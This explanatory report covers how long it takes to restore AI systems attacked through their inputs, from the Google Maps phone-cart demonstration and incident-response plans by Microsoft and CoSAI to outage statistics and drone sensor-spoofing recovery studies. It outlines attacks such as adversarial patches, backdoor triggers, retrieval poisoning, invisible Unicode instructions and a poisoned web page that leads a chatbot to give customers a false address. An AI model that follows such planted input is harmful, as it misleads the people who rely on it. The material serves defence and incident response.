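# How long it takes to restore an AI system attacked through its input data

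## What an attack through input data changes, and how restoration time is measured

An input-data attack corrupts what a deployed AI system reads while it runs, but leaves its model's weights unchanged. The corrupted material can be a sensor reading, message, web page, document or stored memory, and it reaches the system through an input channel such as a camera, mailbox or database. Attackers cause some of these failures, researchers and artists have caused others to demonstrate a weakness, and some are accidents. The time an operator needs to restore the system depends largely on whether the corruption ended with the input or remained in something the system stored.

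A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, the weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. If the system does not go on learning while it runs, nothing alters them afterwards. The system takes an input x and computes an output y = f(x, w), where w stands for the weights, and the next input meets exactly the same w. An attacker who can change the input but not the weights makes the model compute f(x + δ, w), where δ is the change, and the result may be badly wrong. Once δ is gone, the model computes f(x, w) again, as it did before the attack, and nobody has had to mend the model. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for them the same input brings back the same range of likely answers, though not the same wording.)

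*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker alters only its input. Researchers have done this by sticking black and white patches on road signs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the training code. This leaves the operator with different weights, w′, and f(x, w′) can be wrong even when x is clean. To repair the model, the operator has to change the weights, either by retraining or by rolling back to an earlier version.

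Backdoor poisoning has features of both poisoning and evasion attacks. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern in an input. If the operator removes the pattern from the inputs, the model behaves normally. From outside, this looks the same as recovery from an evasion attack, but the weights are still compromised.

### The weakness that stays in the model

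Cleaning the input restores the output, but the model's response to the attacked input, f(x + δ, w), is still just as wrong. Anyone who can get δ into the input channel again can cause the same failure. Removing this weakness is therefore a separate goal from restoring service, and is usually much harder.

Attempted defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences by designing each attack around the defence in question. Adversarial training has held up better. Developers generate altered inputs during training and teach the model the correct answer for each one. This is expensive and usually lowers the model's accuracy on clean data. Switching to a different model may not help, because altered inputs crafted against one model often work on another.

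Much of this evidence comes from laboratory work, often on image classifiers. Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical methods in the research literature, and such simple changes are easy to repeat.

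### The false traffic jam on Google Maps

In the simplest example, a performance described in *Google Maps Hacks* (Weckert, 2020), a Berlin artist used 99 phones in a handcart to turn a green street red on Google Maps, which could send drivers another way. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the phones of people on the road, so 99 phones moving slowly along one street look like a queue of cars. The performance was a demonstration, not a malicious attack. It took place in the summer of 2019, according to The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones*, and Weckert made it public in February 2020. He told Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that it took a single day, and he withheld the date so that Google could not trace the accounts.

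The map seems to have returned to normal without any repair. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* relays a newspaper interview in which Weckert said that the cart had no effect while it stood still and that his group often had to pull it up and down the same street before a jam appeared. The street went back to normal when another vehicle using Maps drove past. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) adds that this vehicle was moving at normal speed. Accurate data from one vehicle was apparently enough to correct the false data from 99 phones, which fits Google's statement to 9to5Google that it continuously refreshes its traffic data from several sources.

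Nobody has published how many minutes the recovery took. Weckert says in Vice's *This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps Using a Red Wagon* that he spent an hour or two at each spot, but that is the length of the attack. Nearly all the detail comes from Weckert. The sequence of events is still fairly credible, because a Google Maps engineer wrote publicly that he believed the trick was possible and Google's statement did not dispute it.

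### Four end points

Restoration time is the time from the start of the failure to a stated end point. Four end points are often confused, and a figure given without its end point is hard to use.

- *Attack stopped*: corrupted input no longer reaches the model, because the attacker has left or because the operator has closed the channel.
- *Correct service resumed*: the system again gives correct outputs to its users at its normal level, or at some lower level that the operator states.
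- *Recurrence blocked*: the same attack, and simple variations on it, no longer work.
- *Damage repaired*: the people and systems that relied on the wrong outputs are back where they would have been.

On Google Maps, the first two appear to have been close together. The map did not reach the third for some time, if it ever did, since other people had reportedly repeated the trick by late February 2020, in one case with as few as 20 phones. Google joked at the time that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not yet "cracked" wagons. As for the fourth, Weckert suggested to Vice that the diverted cars might cause a real jam elsewhere, but he had only a subjective feeling that traffic had shifted, and no measurement exists.

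The end points can occur in a different order from the list. An operator may prevent the attack from recurring before resuming service, for example by keeping the system off until a new version is ready. More often, operators resume service first because users are waiting.

### The parts of restoration time

The time to a verified return of service has four parts: detection, containment, repair and verification. Detection runs from the first wrong output until somebody recognises a failure. Containment stops further harm before the cause is removed, often by switching off the system or one of its channels. During repair, the operator removes the bad input, secures the channel, cleans any data the system stored and, if necessary, changes the model. Verification is the check that outputs are correct again. Some systems go through these parts with little human involvement, as Google Maps apparently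 did, while others need a separate team for each part.

Damage outside the AI system is repaired in parallel with the work on the system itself. This outside repair can begin as soon as somebody knows which outputs were wrong, and it may continue long after the system is healthy. If the four parts together take T hours, and the outside repair begins b hours after the start of the failure and lasts d hours, then both jobs are complete after T or b + d hours, whichever is larger. Once b + d is larger, restoring the AI system faster does not shorten the total. This can easily happen when damage has spread to other systems.

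*To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott and Linkov, 2021) gives a rough idea of how long recovery from cyberattacks in general takes. Response teams identify the compromise, isolate and contain it, bring in spare computing resources, clean the affected equipment, reinstall software and restore data from backups. These steps often take hours or even weeks. Kott and Linkov consider a human team useless for a car at speed or a plane in the air, where the response has to come within seconds or less. Their list of steps doesn't include retraining a model, which would add to the time for an AI system that needs it.

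### Service plotted over time

A single duration hides how bad the service was in the meantime. Two systems may both need eight hours, one running at 90 per cent throughout and the other at nothing. Resilience research deals with this by plotting the level of service F(t) against time, which gives a performance curve. The curve falls when the attack takes hold and climbs as the system recovers. Kott and Linkov tentatively define resilience over a mission of length Tₘ as

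R = (area under the curve) / (F(0) × Tₘ)

where F(0) is the normal level. R equals 1 if the system loses no service at all. The loss is the area between the normal level and the actual curve, or F(0) × Tₘ minus the area under the curve.

In an invented example, a parcel depot works from 08:00 to 18:00. A camera system reads the labels and sends 1,000 parcels an hour to the right lorries. At 08:00 on a Monday, parcels begin to arrive with a printed sticker that makes the model misread the address, and 400 of every 1,000 parcels go to the wrong place.

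| Monday | What happens | Correctly sorted per hour | Shortfall in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–11:00 | Nobody has noticed (detection) | 600 | 1,200 |
| 11:00–11:30 | Staff trace the errors and switch the sorter off (containment) | 600 | 200 |
| 11:30–15:30 | Staff sort by hand and build a filter that catches the stickers (repair) | 300 | 2,800 |
| 15:30–16:30 | The sorter runs slowly while staff check its results (verification) | 700 | 300 |
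| 16:30–18:00 | Normal service | 1,000 | 0 |

The depot sorts 10,000 parcels on a normal day. On this day it sorts 5,500 correctly, so R is 0.55 and the loss is 4,500 parcels. Most of the loss, 2,800 parcels, falls in the hours after the staff contain the attack. Switching the sorter off is still sensible, because a late parcel does less harm than one on its way to the wrong city. The curve doesn't show this difference, because both are counted as parcels not correctly sorted.

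The four end points give four different restoration times for this incident, all of them valid. The attack stopped after 3.5 hours, when the sorter shut down and corrupted labels no longer reached the model. Correct service resumed after 8.5 hours. If the last of the 1,400 misdirected parcels reaches its proper address at noon on Friday, the damage is repaired after 100 hours. The filter recognises only one sticker design. If the depot needs six weeks to train and install a model that reads labels correctly under many designs, recurrence is blocked after six weeks.

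R also depends on when the measurement ends. Suppose the staff had chosen a cruder filter, ready at 11:30, which sends every stickered parcel to be sorted by hand but also holds back legitimate parcels (false positives), so that output settles at 900 an hour. By Monday evening the crude filter looks far better than the slower repair, with 7,950 parcels correctly sorted and an R of about 0.80. But its shortfall grows by 100 parcels an hour for as long as it stays in place. At 12:30 on Thursday the total reaches 4,500, matching the slower repair's, and from then on the crude filter is the worse choice. Kott and Linkov acknowledge that researchers have yet to settle how to quantify functionality. For an AI system the period chosen matters at least as much, because a hasty filter can leave a small permanent loss that a one-day measurement will miss.

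### Whether the system kept anything

The parcel sorter doesn't store the labels it reads. Suppose instead that it saved every address in a customer file and used the file to fill in labels that were hard to read. The stickers would then have left false addresses in the file, and the sorter would misroute some clean parcels on Tuesday, even with no attacker present. Persistent state is anything that a system keeps after reading an input. It includes memories, stored documents, estimates of position and, in systems that continue to learn while they run, the weights. If s is the persistent state other than the weights, the output is y = f(x, s, w), so y can be wrong even when x is clean.

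The first thing to establish in any incident is whether the system kept anything from the bad input. If it kept nothing, it can recover as soon as the next clean reading arrives. If it did, somebody has to find and delete the stored material, or return the store to a version from before the corruption began, which requires knowing when that was.

Classifications of attacks sort cases somewhat differently. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, places twelve types of attack on four surfaces: training, model, input and output. The input surface includes user prompts, sensors, external systems, and the knowledge that a system stores or looks up. Inputs that a model continues to learn from belong to the training surface, even if they arrive as ordinary messages. The 2026 edition adds knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants data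 in a collection that the system consults. This had no separate entry in an earlier list of eleven types, which Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu matched against NIST's categories in *Securing AI Systems* (2025).

This grouping is more useful for describing how an attacker gets into the system than for studying restoration, because it combines false sensor readings, which the next reading may replace, with false documents, which stay until somebody removes them.

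To help tell the cases apart, the operator gives known clean inputs to the running system and to a fresh copy with the same weights and empty storage. If only the running system errs, the stored material is probably the cause. If both err on inputs that the model used to handle correctly, the weights may be the cause. Correct answers from both are only weak evidence that the system is clean, because a planted document may affect only certain questions and a backdoor has no effect until its pattern appears.

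Stored data is easy to overlook when an attack also has a visible effect, as it did on Google Maps. In *Google Maps 101*, a product manager's account of the service, Lau (2020) explains that live location data show current traffic, while machine learning combines them with a database of past traffic to predict conditions later in a journey. By September 2020, Google was favouring patterns from the previous two to four weeks, but it made this change because of the pandemic, after Weckert's walk. It is not publicly known whether his false jam entered the database. An hour or two on a single day would probably have had little effect on it. But according to Google's developer documentation, historical data matter more on roads with few live signals, and the cart worked only on otherwise empty streets. The red line could have vanished as soon as a car drove by, while predictions for the same street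 could have stayed slightly wrong until the false record lost its influence.

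## Two published response plans and the monitoring they depend on

An operator whose AI system starts giving wrong answers has to act before knowing whether the system stored anything from the bad input. Microsoft and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that publishes open security guidance, have each issued a response plan for AI incidents of every kind, including input-data attacks. Both plans start with the inputs but allow for changes to the model as well. The times they give are targets, and measured times come from separate studies, mostly of ordinary faults.

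### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft's blog post *Incident response for AI* describes a three-stage approach, which the company's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recasts as guidance for other organisations. Responders first aim to reduce active harm within an hour by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters and restricting access, without waiting for a diagnosis. Over the next 24 hours, they search for patterns and extend these measures to variants, which may number in the thousands, too many to review by hand. In the third stage, they fix the problem at its source, which includes updating classifiers (the models that sort acceptable from unacceptable material), adjusting the main model and changing the wider system.

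The third stage has no time limit. According to the blog post, it takes longer, which is acceptable because the first two stages have gained time for it. The guidance lists its duration as "days/weeks". Microsoft doesn't specify whether "model adjustments" means changing a setting, retraining, or something in between.

Microsoft wants at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. Because the hour starts at the declaration, an organisation could meet that target even if the attack had run unnoticed for a week.

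The first stage reaches only the "attack stopped" end point of the four at best, and only for inputs that responders already recognise. The second stage deals with simple variations, and the third is supposed to block recurrence. Microsoft calls lists of allowed and blocked inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. None of the stages covers repairing damage outside the AI system.

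Microsoft wants a monitoring period after each stage, in which staff test the fix under varied conditions. A language model's answers vary, so one clean test is weak evidence that the fix works. If an attack works on one attempt in 20, a filter that does nothing would still pass a single test 95 per cent of the time. Staff would need to run 59 independent tests to bring the chance of such a filter passing all of them below 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Testing a filter can therefore take much longer than writing it.

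### The coalition's framework

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (27 October 2025) covers language models, systems that look up documents before answering, and agents that use tools. For short-term containment, it lists applying emergency prompt filters, rate limits and other access restrictions; isolating components; and blocking users or internet addresses.

Other measures depend on the system's design. For a plain language model, responders check inputs more strictly, filter content and lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For an agent, they disable tools and tighten permissions, since the worst harm may come from its actions rather than its text. If a system has a memory or retrieval store, they also reset or quarantine it. All these measures reduce service somewhat. For example, an agent without its tools can still hold a conversation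 but can't book a flight.

CoSAI allows for cases in which repairing the input is not enough. When it announced the framework, CoSAI (2025) asked whether responders should return to an earlier model version, purge poisoned memory or rebuild a database. The framework lists model rollback both as a containment measure and as a step for removing the cause. For recovery, CoSAI tells operators to "recreate or retrain from trusted baselines", then test the result for robustness, bias and performance before restoring full service.

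Whether this applies to an input-data attack depends on what the attack changed. If the weights are unchanged, rollback gains little unless a recent update introduced the weakness. CoSAI's recovery advice partly reflects this distinction, since one passage calls for retraining if the incident involved training data. But an input attack can become a training-data attack. CoSAI points out that user inputs may later be used for training, and wants operators to track which ones are. Otherwise, a bad input that a filter would have stopped could affect the weights of the next version.

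The tables of containment and recovery measures give no times for any of this. CoSAI does say that the review afterwards should take place within one or two weeks of resolution. The framework follows NIST's general guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, which NIST revised for the third time in 2025. By CoSAI's account, this revision replaced the older sequence of steps with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. CoSAI puts a quick swap to a safe copy of the model under "respond" and retraining under "recover". Microsoft still refers its readers to revision 2.

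Microsoft's plan puts containment before investigation, although the two may run in parallel, while CoSAI's plan puts forensic copying before containment. The order matters when responders wipe a memory or replace a model, because the deleted material may be the only evidence of what the attacker planted. It doesn't matter when they block an internet address, since nothing is lost. Responders could satisfy both plans in most cases by closing the input channel first, then copying, then deleting.

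Many operators also run a model owned by an outside provider. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness and the security of the machines that run it, and the customer responsible for prompts, application filters and incident detection. A customer can therefore carry out most of Microsoft's first two stages alone, but may have to wait for the provider to finish the third.

### The records each step needs

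A responder can block a known-bad input only if somebody has kept it. CoSAI lists fields to log for each interaction, including the time, the identity of the user or machine, and the six kinds of record below.

| Record | What it makes possible | What responders cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | Finding the attacker's text and writing a filter for it | What the filter has to match, and which variants are in use |
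| Outputs | Finding the wrong answers and correcting them | What the system actually told people |
| Retrieved documents | Tracing a wrong answer to its source and quarantining that source | Whether the bad text came from the user or from a document |
| Tool calls | Listing the messages sent, files changed or payments made | What the system did elsewhere, and so what needs repair |
| Model name and version | Checking whether the failure began with an update, and choosing a version to return to | Whether rollback is likely to help |
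| Session identifiers | Joining the steps of one attack across several services | Whether ten suspicious events belong to one attack or to ten |

Records of outputs are especially hard to replace. In ordinary software, an investigator who has the input can usually run the program again and watch it fail. But CoSAI warns that rerunning an AI model on the same input will generally give a different output, so a rerun shows only what the model might have told the customer.

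Keeping good records conflicts with privacy, so AI services often log little, delete it soon and strip out names. Microsoft acknowledges that these defaults limit what investigators can later establish, and advises organisations to settle the conflict before an incident. On 9 June 2026 Microsoft introduced a playbook for investigating its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* gives the playbook's title as *See What Happened*. Microsoft describes the underlying records as "metadata-first", meaning that they identify who used the system, when, and which resources it accessed. These records are enough to find every user whose assistant opened a suspect file, but an investigator needs the file itself, as it stood at the time, to learn which sentence misled the assistant.

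Investigators increasingly use AI to read these logs, and a log of an attack contains the attacker's text. CoSAI warns that attackers may also target AI-based forensic tools, and suggests running those tools in an isolated environment.

### A fast filter after a slow discovery

In a hypothetical example, a furniture shop's chatbot reads its suppliers' web pages to answer customers. An attacker alters one page so that the chatbot gives out a false address for returned goods, which it does 60 times an hour, day and night.

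- Tuesday, 09:00: the first customer receives the false address.
- Wednesday, 15:00: after several complaints, an employee sees the pattern and declares an incident.
- Wednesday, 15:20: staff cut the chatbot off from the suppliers' pages.
- Wednesday, 15:30: they finish a filter that removes the false text.
- Wednesday, 16:30: they complete their tests and restore normal service.

Correct service resumed after 31.5 hours, of which detection took 30, or 95 per cent. An alarm within an hour of the first wrong answer would have cut the total to 2.5 hours, while writing the filter instantly would have saved only ten minutes. The staff contained the attack 20 minutes after declaring it, within Microsoft's 60-minute target. By then the chatbot had given out the false address 1,820 times, including 1,800 times before the declaration.

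When an attack is detected late, some of the records may already have been deleted. If the shop deletes its chat logs after 24 hours, by 15:00 on Wednesday it has lost everything from before 15:00 on Tuesday. Staff can write to the customers who received the last 1,440 false answers before the declaration, but they cannot identify those who received the first 360. Operators have to keep logs for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed, and few can know in advance how long that is.

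### Measured detection and repair times

The best measurements cover outages and faults such as overloaded processors, wrong settings and code bugs. They show how quickly operators of AI services notice and fix problems in general, which is a reasonable starting point for estimating recovery from attacks, though attacks probably take longer.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms in generative AI services, 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent. This is partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Incidents that people reported took longer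 to mitigate than those that monitors caught.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) later found that monitors did somewhat better. It analysed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. Automatic alerts came before any customer's report in about 74 per cent of them. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because the second study left out minor incidents.

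Both probably overstate how often a monitor would catch an input-data attack. About 74 per cent of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied produced the standard error code for an internal server failure, which a machine can count. The furniture shop's chatbot gave wrong answers promptly and fluently, and produced no error codes. The nearest equivalent in the older data is what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, where the service runs normally but its output is bad. This made up 14.5 per cent of the severe incidents they examined closely, and they note that users are often the ones who find it.

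The clearest breakdown of a single outage is for ChatGPT's failure of 10 April 2024, which *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed from OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI's team began investigating at 17:56, identified the cause at 20:39, had a fix running at 20:49 and declared the incident resolved at 20:56. Finding the cause took 163 of the 180 minutes, and the repair took ten. Users had begun reporting trouble at about 17:30, so the official three hours leave out nearly half an hour of failure. The search for the cause was unusually long, since the study's average was about 39 minutes. Many incidents can't be broken down this way, because only 205 of the study's 542 incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI record when the team identified the problem.

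The same study gives total outage minutes for eight services up to August 2024. Dividing each total by the service's number of outages gives averages between 67 and 105 minutes. Claude's outages averaged 101 minutes and ChatGPT's 74, yet Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's failures take longer to resolve. This is probably because they count a failure as resolved when the team closes the incident, which may not be when users get the service back.

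*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026, provides more recent data. It contains 709 disruptions at 17 model vendors, each lasting between one and 24 hours. They total 2,586.5 hours, or about 3.6 hours each if none overlapped. This average is a poor estimate of how long a typical incident lasts, because Wu's duration limits exclude more than three quarters of the incidents recorded at these vendors.

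Wu also found that on the day of an eight-hour disruption to the AI service, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell to about two thirds of the expected level. It was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Trading programs already in use continued as before. Developers who relied on the service apparently had their work interrupted for days, although the service was back within hours.

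Incident times recorded inside a company are much longer than those on public status pages. Ranganathan and colleagues measured the time from the onset of each incident to its mitigation. A quarter of the severe incidents took more than about 32 hours in April 2025 and more than about 49 hours in May. Some of the delay is deliberate, since staff handle one class of these incidents only during business hours. Still, many of the incidents would have lasted longer than the first two stages of Microsoft's plan.

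In 48 per cent of the 156 incidents in the same records, operators took no action beyond watching, because the fault passed or the system recovered on its own. They restored service with an urgent change to code or settings in 28 per cent, and these repairs took the longest because staff had to validate them first. They added computing capacity in about 10 per cent, restarted machines in 9 per cent and redirected traffic in 4 per cent.

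In the older data, Chen and colleagues attribute 22.4 per cent of repairs to improvised fixes, 19.7 per cent to recovery without intervention and 15.2 per cent to rollback of software or settings. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 per cent by correcting code, because a new version has to be tested and released. They preferred whatever restored service soonest, which is also the principle behind Microsoft's first stage. Even so, mitigation took an average of 1.12 units of time, compared with 0.65 for other cloud services (Microsoft withheld the real durations). Neither study has a separate category for retraining, but this is weak evidence about recovery from attacks, because retraining a model would not fix a problem such as an overloaded processor.

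Two of the cases that Chen and colleagues describe come closer to an input-data attack. In one, a malicious user got round the limit on how many images a single request could ask for. Engineers blocked the user, then switched on a check that enforced a maximum for each request. The other case was a weakness that an attacker could have exploited. Language models can read certain Unicode characters that are invisible on the screen, so a request could carry instructions that its sender never saw. The engineers added code that strips this whole range of characters from every request. Although this is an input filter, it took a software release to put in place. It works without anyone having to recognise a particular attack.

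## Drones and vehicles with falsified sensor readings

A drone attacked in flight has to recover on board, without human help, while it keeps moving. It can't wait an hour for someone to contain the attack. Its controller may read the sensors and adjust the motors 400 times a second, so a false reading affects the flight almost at once, and switching the controller off would bring the drone down.

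Most published methods follow the same sequence. Software compares each sensor reading with a predicted value. If the two differ too much, it identifies the sensor giving false readings and stops using it (sensor isolation). It then estimates the drone's true position, speed and tilt from the last trusted readings and the commands issued since (state reconstruction). Finally, it steers the drone to a safe state before a deadline, after which the drone might hit something or go out of control.

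A position estimate is persistent state, so it can stay wrong after the false sensor readings stop. This makes these experiments relevant to AI systems, even though the attacks don't change a model's weights and many of the machines run on conventional control software with no neural network.

### Predicting the state without the sensor

Let sₖ be the state of the drone at step k, and uₖ the command it receives. The simplest prediction of the next state is

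sₖ₊₁ = A sₖ + B uₖ

where A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next (a moving drone keeps moving) and B describes what the command adds. The software starts from the last trusted state and applies the formula once for every step since, using the saved commands. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes this as rolling the state forward, and requires all the stored values to come from the same instant. A position from one moment and a speed from another would describe a state the drone was never in.

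Each prediction is slightly wrong, and the next one builds on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, prove a limit on the total. If a single step is wrong by at most ε, the error after i steps is at most

ε × (1 + |A| + |A|² + … + |A|ⁱ⁻¹)

where |A| is the most that A can magnify an error in one step. If |A| is 1, the limit rises by ε at every step. If |A| is 1.1, it reaches about 16ε after ten steps and 1,164ε after 50. Only when |A| is below 1 does it level off, at 10ε for a value of 0.9. Any error in the starting state comes on top.

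If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and its speed estimate is 2 per cent wrong, its estimated position drifts from the true one by 0.2 metres each second and uses up a 5-metre safety margin in 25 seconds. The 25 seconds start at the last trusted reading, so an alarm ten seconds later leaves only 15. Position error can grow faster if the acceleration estimate is wrong. With a constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared, the position error is half of that times the square of the elapsed time, and the same margin lasts ten seconds.

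The remaining sensors can sometimes prevent the drift. A drone that loses its speed sensor but keeps satellite navigation can work out its speed from successive positions. It can't work out its position from speed readings alone, because they show how far it has moved but not where it started. Segovia, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber-Resilience Evaluation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this into a test for designers: a system can withstand the loss of t sensors if the others still determine its whole state, whichever t are lost.

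### Ten seconds on predicted readings

In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (2020), Choi, Kate and colleagues built "software sensors" for six vehicles, four simulated and two real. They fitted the coefficients of standard equations to logs of each vehicle's normal operation, without using a neural network, then used the equations to compute what each physical sensor should read.

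On one of the real vehicles, a 3DR Solo quadrotor, the software adds up the differences between predicted and actual readings over windows of 575 milliseconds. In normal flight, it resets the prediction to the actual reading at the start of each window to keep drift from building up. If the total difference passes a threshold, the software uses the prediction in place of the sensor. It switches back to the physical sensor once the predicted and actual readings have agreed for long enough.

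The researchers lacked the equipment for a physical attack, so they inserted false values through the Solo drone's software. In one test, they falsified the readings from all three gyroscopes, which measure rotation, while the drone hovered. It turned over and crashed without recovery, but wobbled and stayed in place when recovery was used.

In simulated light and moderate wind, vehicles stayed within 3 metres of their correct position for at least ten seconds. This time fell sharply in winds above 20 miles per hour. It also fell to about three seconds when all the gyroscope readings were false, although Choi and colleagues could extend it by using the accelerometer and compass. They compare their ten seconds with studies in which drivers needed three to seven seconds to take over from a highly automated car. A drone pilot who is far away or not watching may need longer than those drivers,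 and three seconds would be too short for most of the drivers themselves.

The detector made no errors in 20 normal missions and 20 attacked ones, though that is too few to rule out occasional false alarms.

Choi and colleagues aim to prevent an immediate crash and gain enough time for an emergency landing or for a person to take over. This is closer to containment than to restoring normal service, which they do not claim to do.

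### Deadlines of a fraction of a second

A drone can fly on predictions for up to ten seconds if the detector reacts promptly. A vehicle that has already gone off course may have far less time, so Zhang and colleagues calculate a deadline for recovery. Starting from the last trusted state, their software works out the range of states the vehicle could be in at each later step, given the possible prediction error. The deadline is the last step before this range touches an unsafe state. The software then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for a sequence of commands that brings the vehicle into a target range by the deadline without passing through an unsafe state.

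In one simulation, a vehicle turns by driving its wheels at different speeds. The difference should be about 1 metre per second and becomes unsafe above 2.75. The attack subtracts 1.5 from the reading, so the controller makes the vehicle turn more sharply than it should. The alarm comes 1.6 seconds after the attack starts, and the calculated deadline for recovery is 60 milliseconds, or three control steps, after the alarm. The software finds the recovery commands in less than one millisecond, and the vehicle returns to its target range in time. An earlier method, which sets no deadline, is too slow.

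Detection took 96 per cent of the 1.66 seconds between the start of the attack and the deadline, about the same share as for the furniture shop's chatbot. But for the vehicle, an alarm a tenth of a second later might have come too late for any recovery. Other attacks and vehicles left somewhat more time between the alarm and the deadline: 80 and 100 milliseconds when the attacker delayed or replayed the same vehicle's readings, and 280 to 400 milliseconds for a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor's equations were more complicated and took up to 11 milliseconds to solve, over half of a 20-millisecond control step.

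All 15 simulated attacks ended in recovery. However, the researchers chose the detection times and gave the software the starting time of each attack. Their guarantee holds only if that starting time is right and the true prediction error stays below the assumed ε. It also doesn't ensure that a safe sequence of commands exists. If the vehicle is at the edge of the unsafe range when the alarm comes, the method fails.

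Deadlines depend mostly on the physical process. *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (Hau, Castellanos and Zhou, 2020) applies a similar measure, time-to-critical-state, to a model of a water treatment plant. In its simplest example, a falsely low water-level reading keeps the inlet pump running until a tank overflows. If the tank is large, an operator may have time to check the level in person before it overflows.

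### Finding the false sensor

After an alarm, software can ignore every sensor and fly on predictions alone. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, tested this worst-case approach on a real drone. They falsified two of its five types of sensor, satellite navigation and the accelerometer, while the other three remained correct. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres, but without any height readings the software did not detect that the drone had reached that height, and it climbed to 18. A second attack, during landing, added about 20 seconds to the descent, and the drone touched down 15 metres from its destination.

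Their own system, DeLorean, isolates only the sensors whose readings appear false. After an alarm, it checks four consecutive values of each part of the estimated state, such as height or tilt. If the values keep jumping by more than they ever did in attack-free missions, DeLorean marks the corresponding sensor as false. It identified the right sensors in 95 per cent of simulated attacks, against 56 to 63 per cent for three simpler methods. In a repeat of the two-sensor test, the same drone strayed by only 1.5 metres during take-off and landed at its destination.

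Dash and colleagues also compared four recovery methods in simulation. Two were Choi and colleagues' software sensors and the controller from *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021), which was built with machine learning to resist false readings. The table gives the percentage of missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination.

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Worst-case approach | DeLorean |
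|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

DeLorean's advantage shrinks as more sensors are falsified. It disappears when all five are false, because DeLorean then has no correct sensor left to keep using and does exactly what the worst-case approach does. The learned controller was perfect against one false sensor but no better than the software sensors against two, so machine learning alone did not solve the problem of simultaneous attacks.

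The poor result for software sensors seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who reported success in all their tests. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups defined success. Choi and colleagues counted a vehicle that stayed close to its course for some seconds as a success, whereas Dash and colleagues required it to complete the mission, which is closer to "correct service resumed". Dash and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that an emergency landing may put a drone down on bad terrain or in the attacker's hands. They also ran the comparison themselves, on a problem that DeLorean was designed for.

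DeLorean did about as well on three real drones and a ground rover. The vehicles completed every mission when up to three types of sensor were falsified, and 80 per cent when all five were. No vehicle crashed, and those that failed missed their targets by 15.6 metres on average.

Here too, the researchers inserted the false values in software. They assumed that the attacker's equipment works within 200 metres and that the route has no obstacles. The two attacks in the repeated drone test lasted 25 and 20 seconds. A success rate of about 80 per cent with no reliable sensor is impressive, but it applies to short attacks. At the drift of 0.2 metres per second in the earlier example, a drone would be 12 metres off after one minute and 60 metres off after five.

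### When the trusted state is already false

Rolling an earlier state forward only helps if that state is sound. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) points out that recovery software has to establish when the attack began as well as which components are corrupted. The time of the alarm is a poor estimate of when the attack began, because detection takes time. Software that starts from the state just before the alarm may therefore use one that the attacker has already shifted.

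DeLorean deals with this by storing states in successive windows. When an alarm comes, it discards the current window and uses the one before. The window has to be longer than an attack can stay hidden, so the researchers measured how long that was. They detected a slow attack on all sensors within 3.3 seconds, but one on satellite navigation alone could go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds, so they set windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. A longer window is safer against hidden attacks, but recovery then starts from an older state. For the drone flying at 10 metres per second, starting from a state that is 15 seconds old already uses up 3 of the 5 metres.

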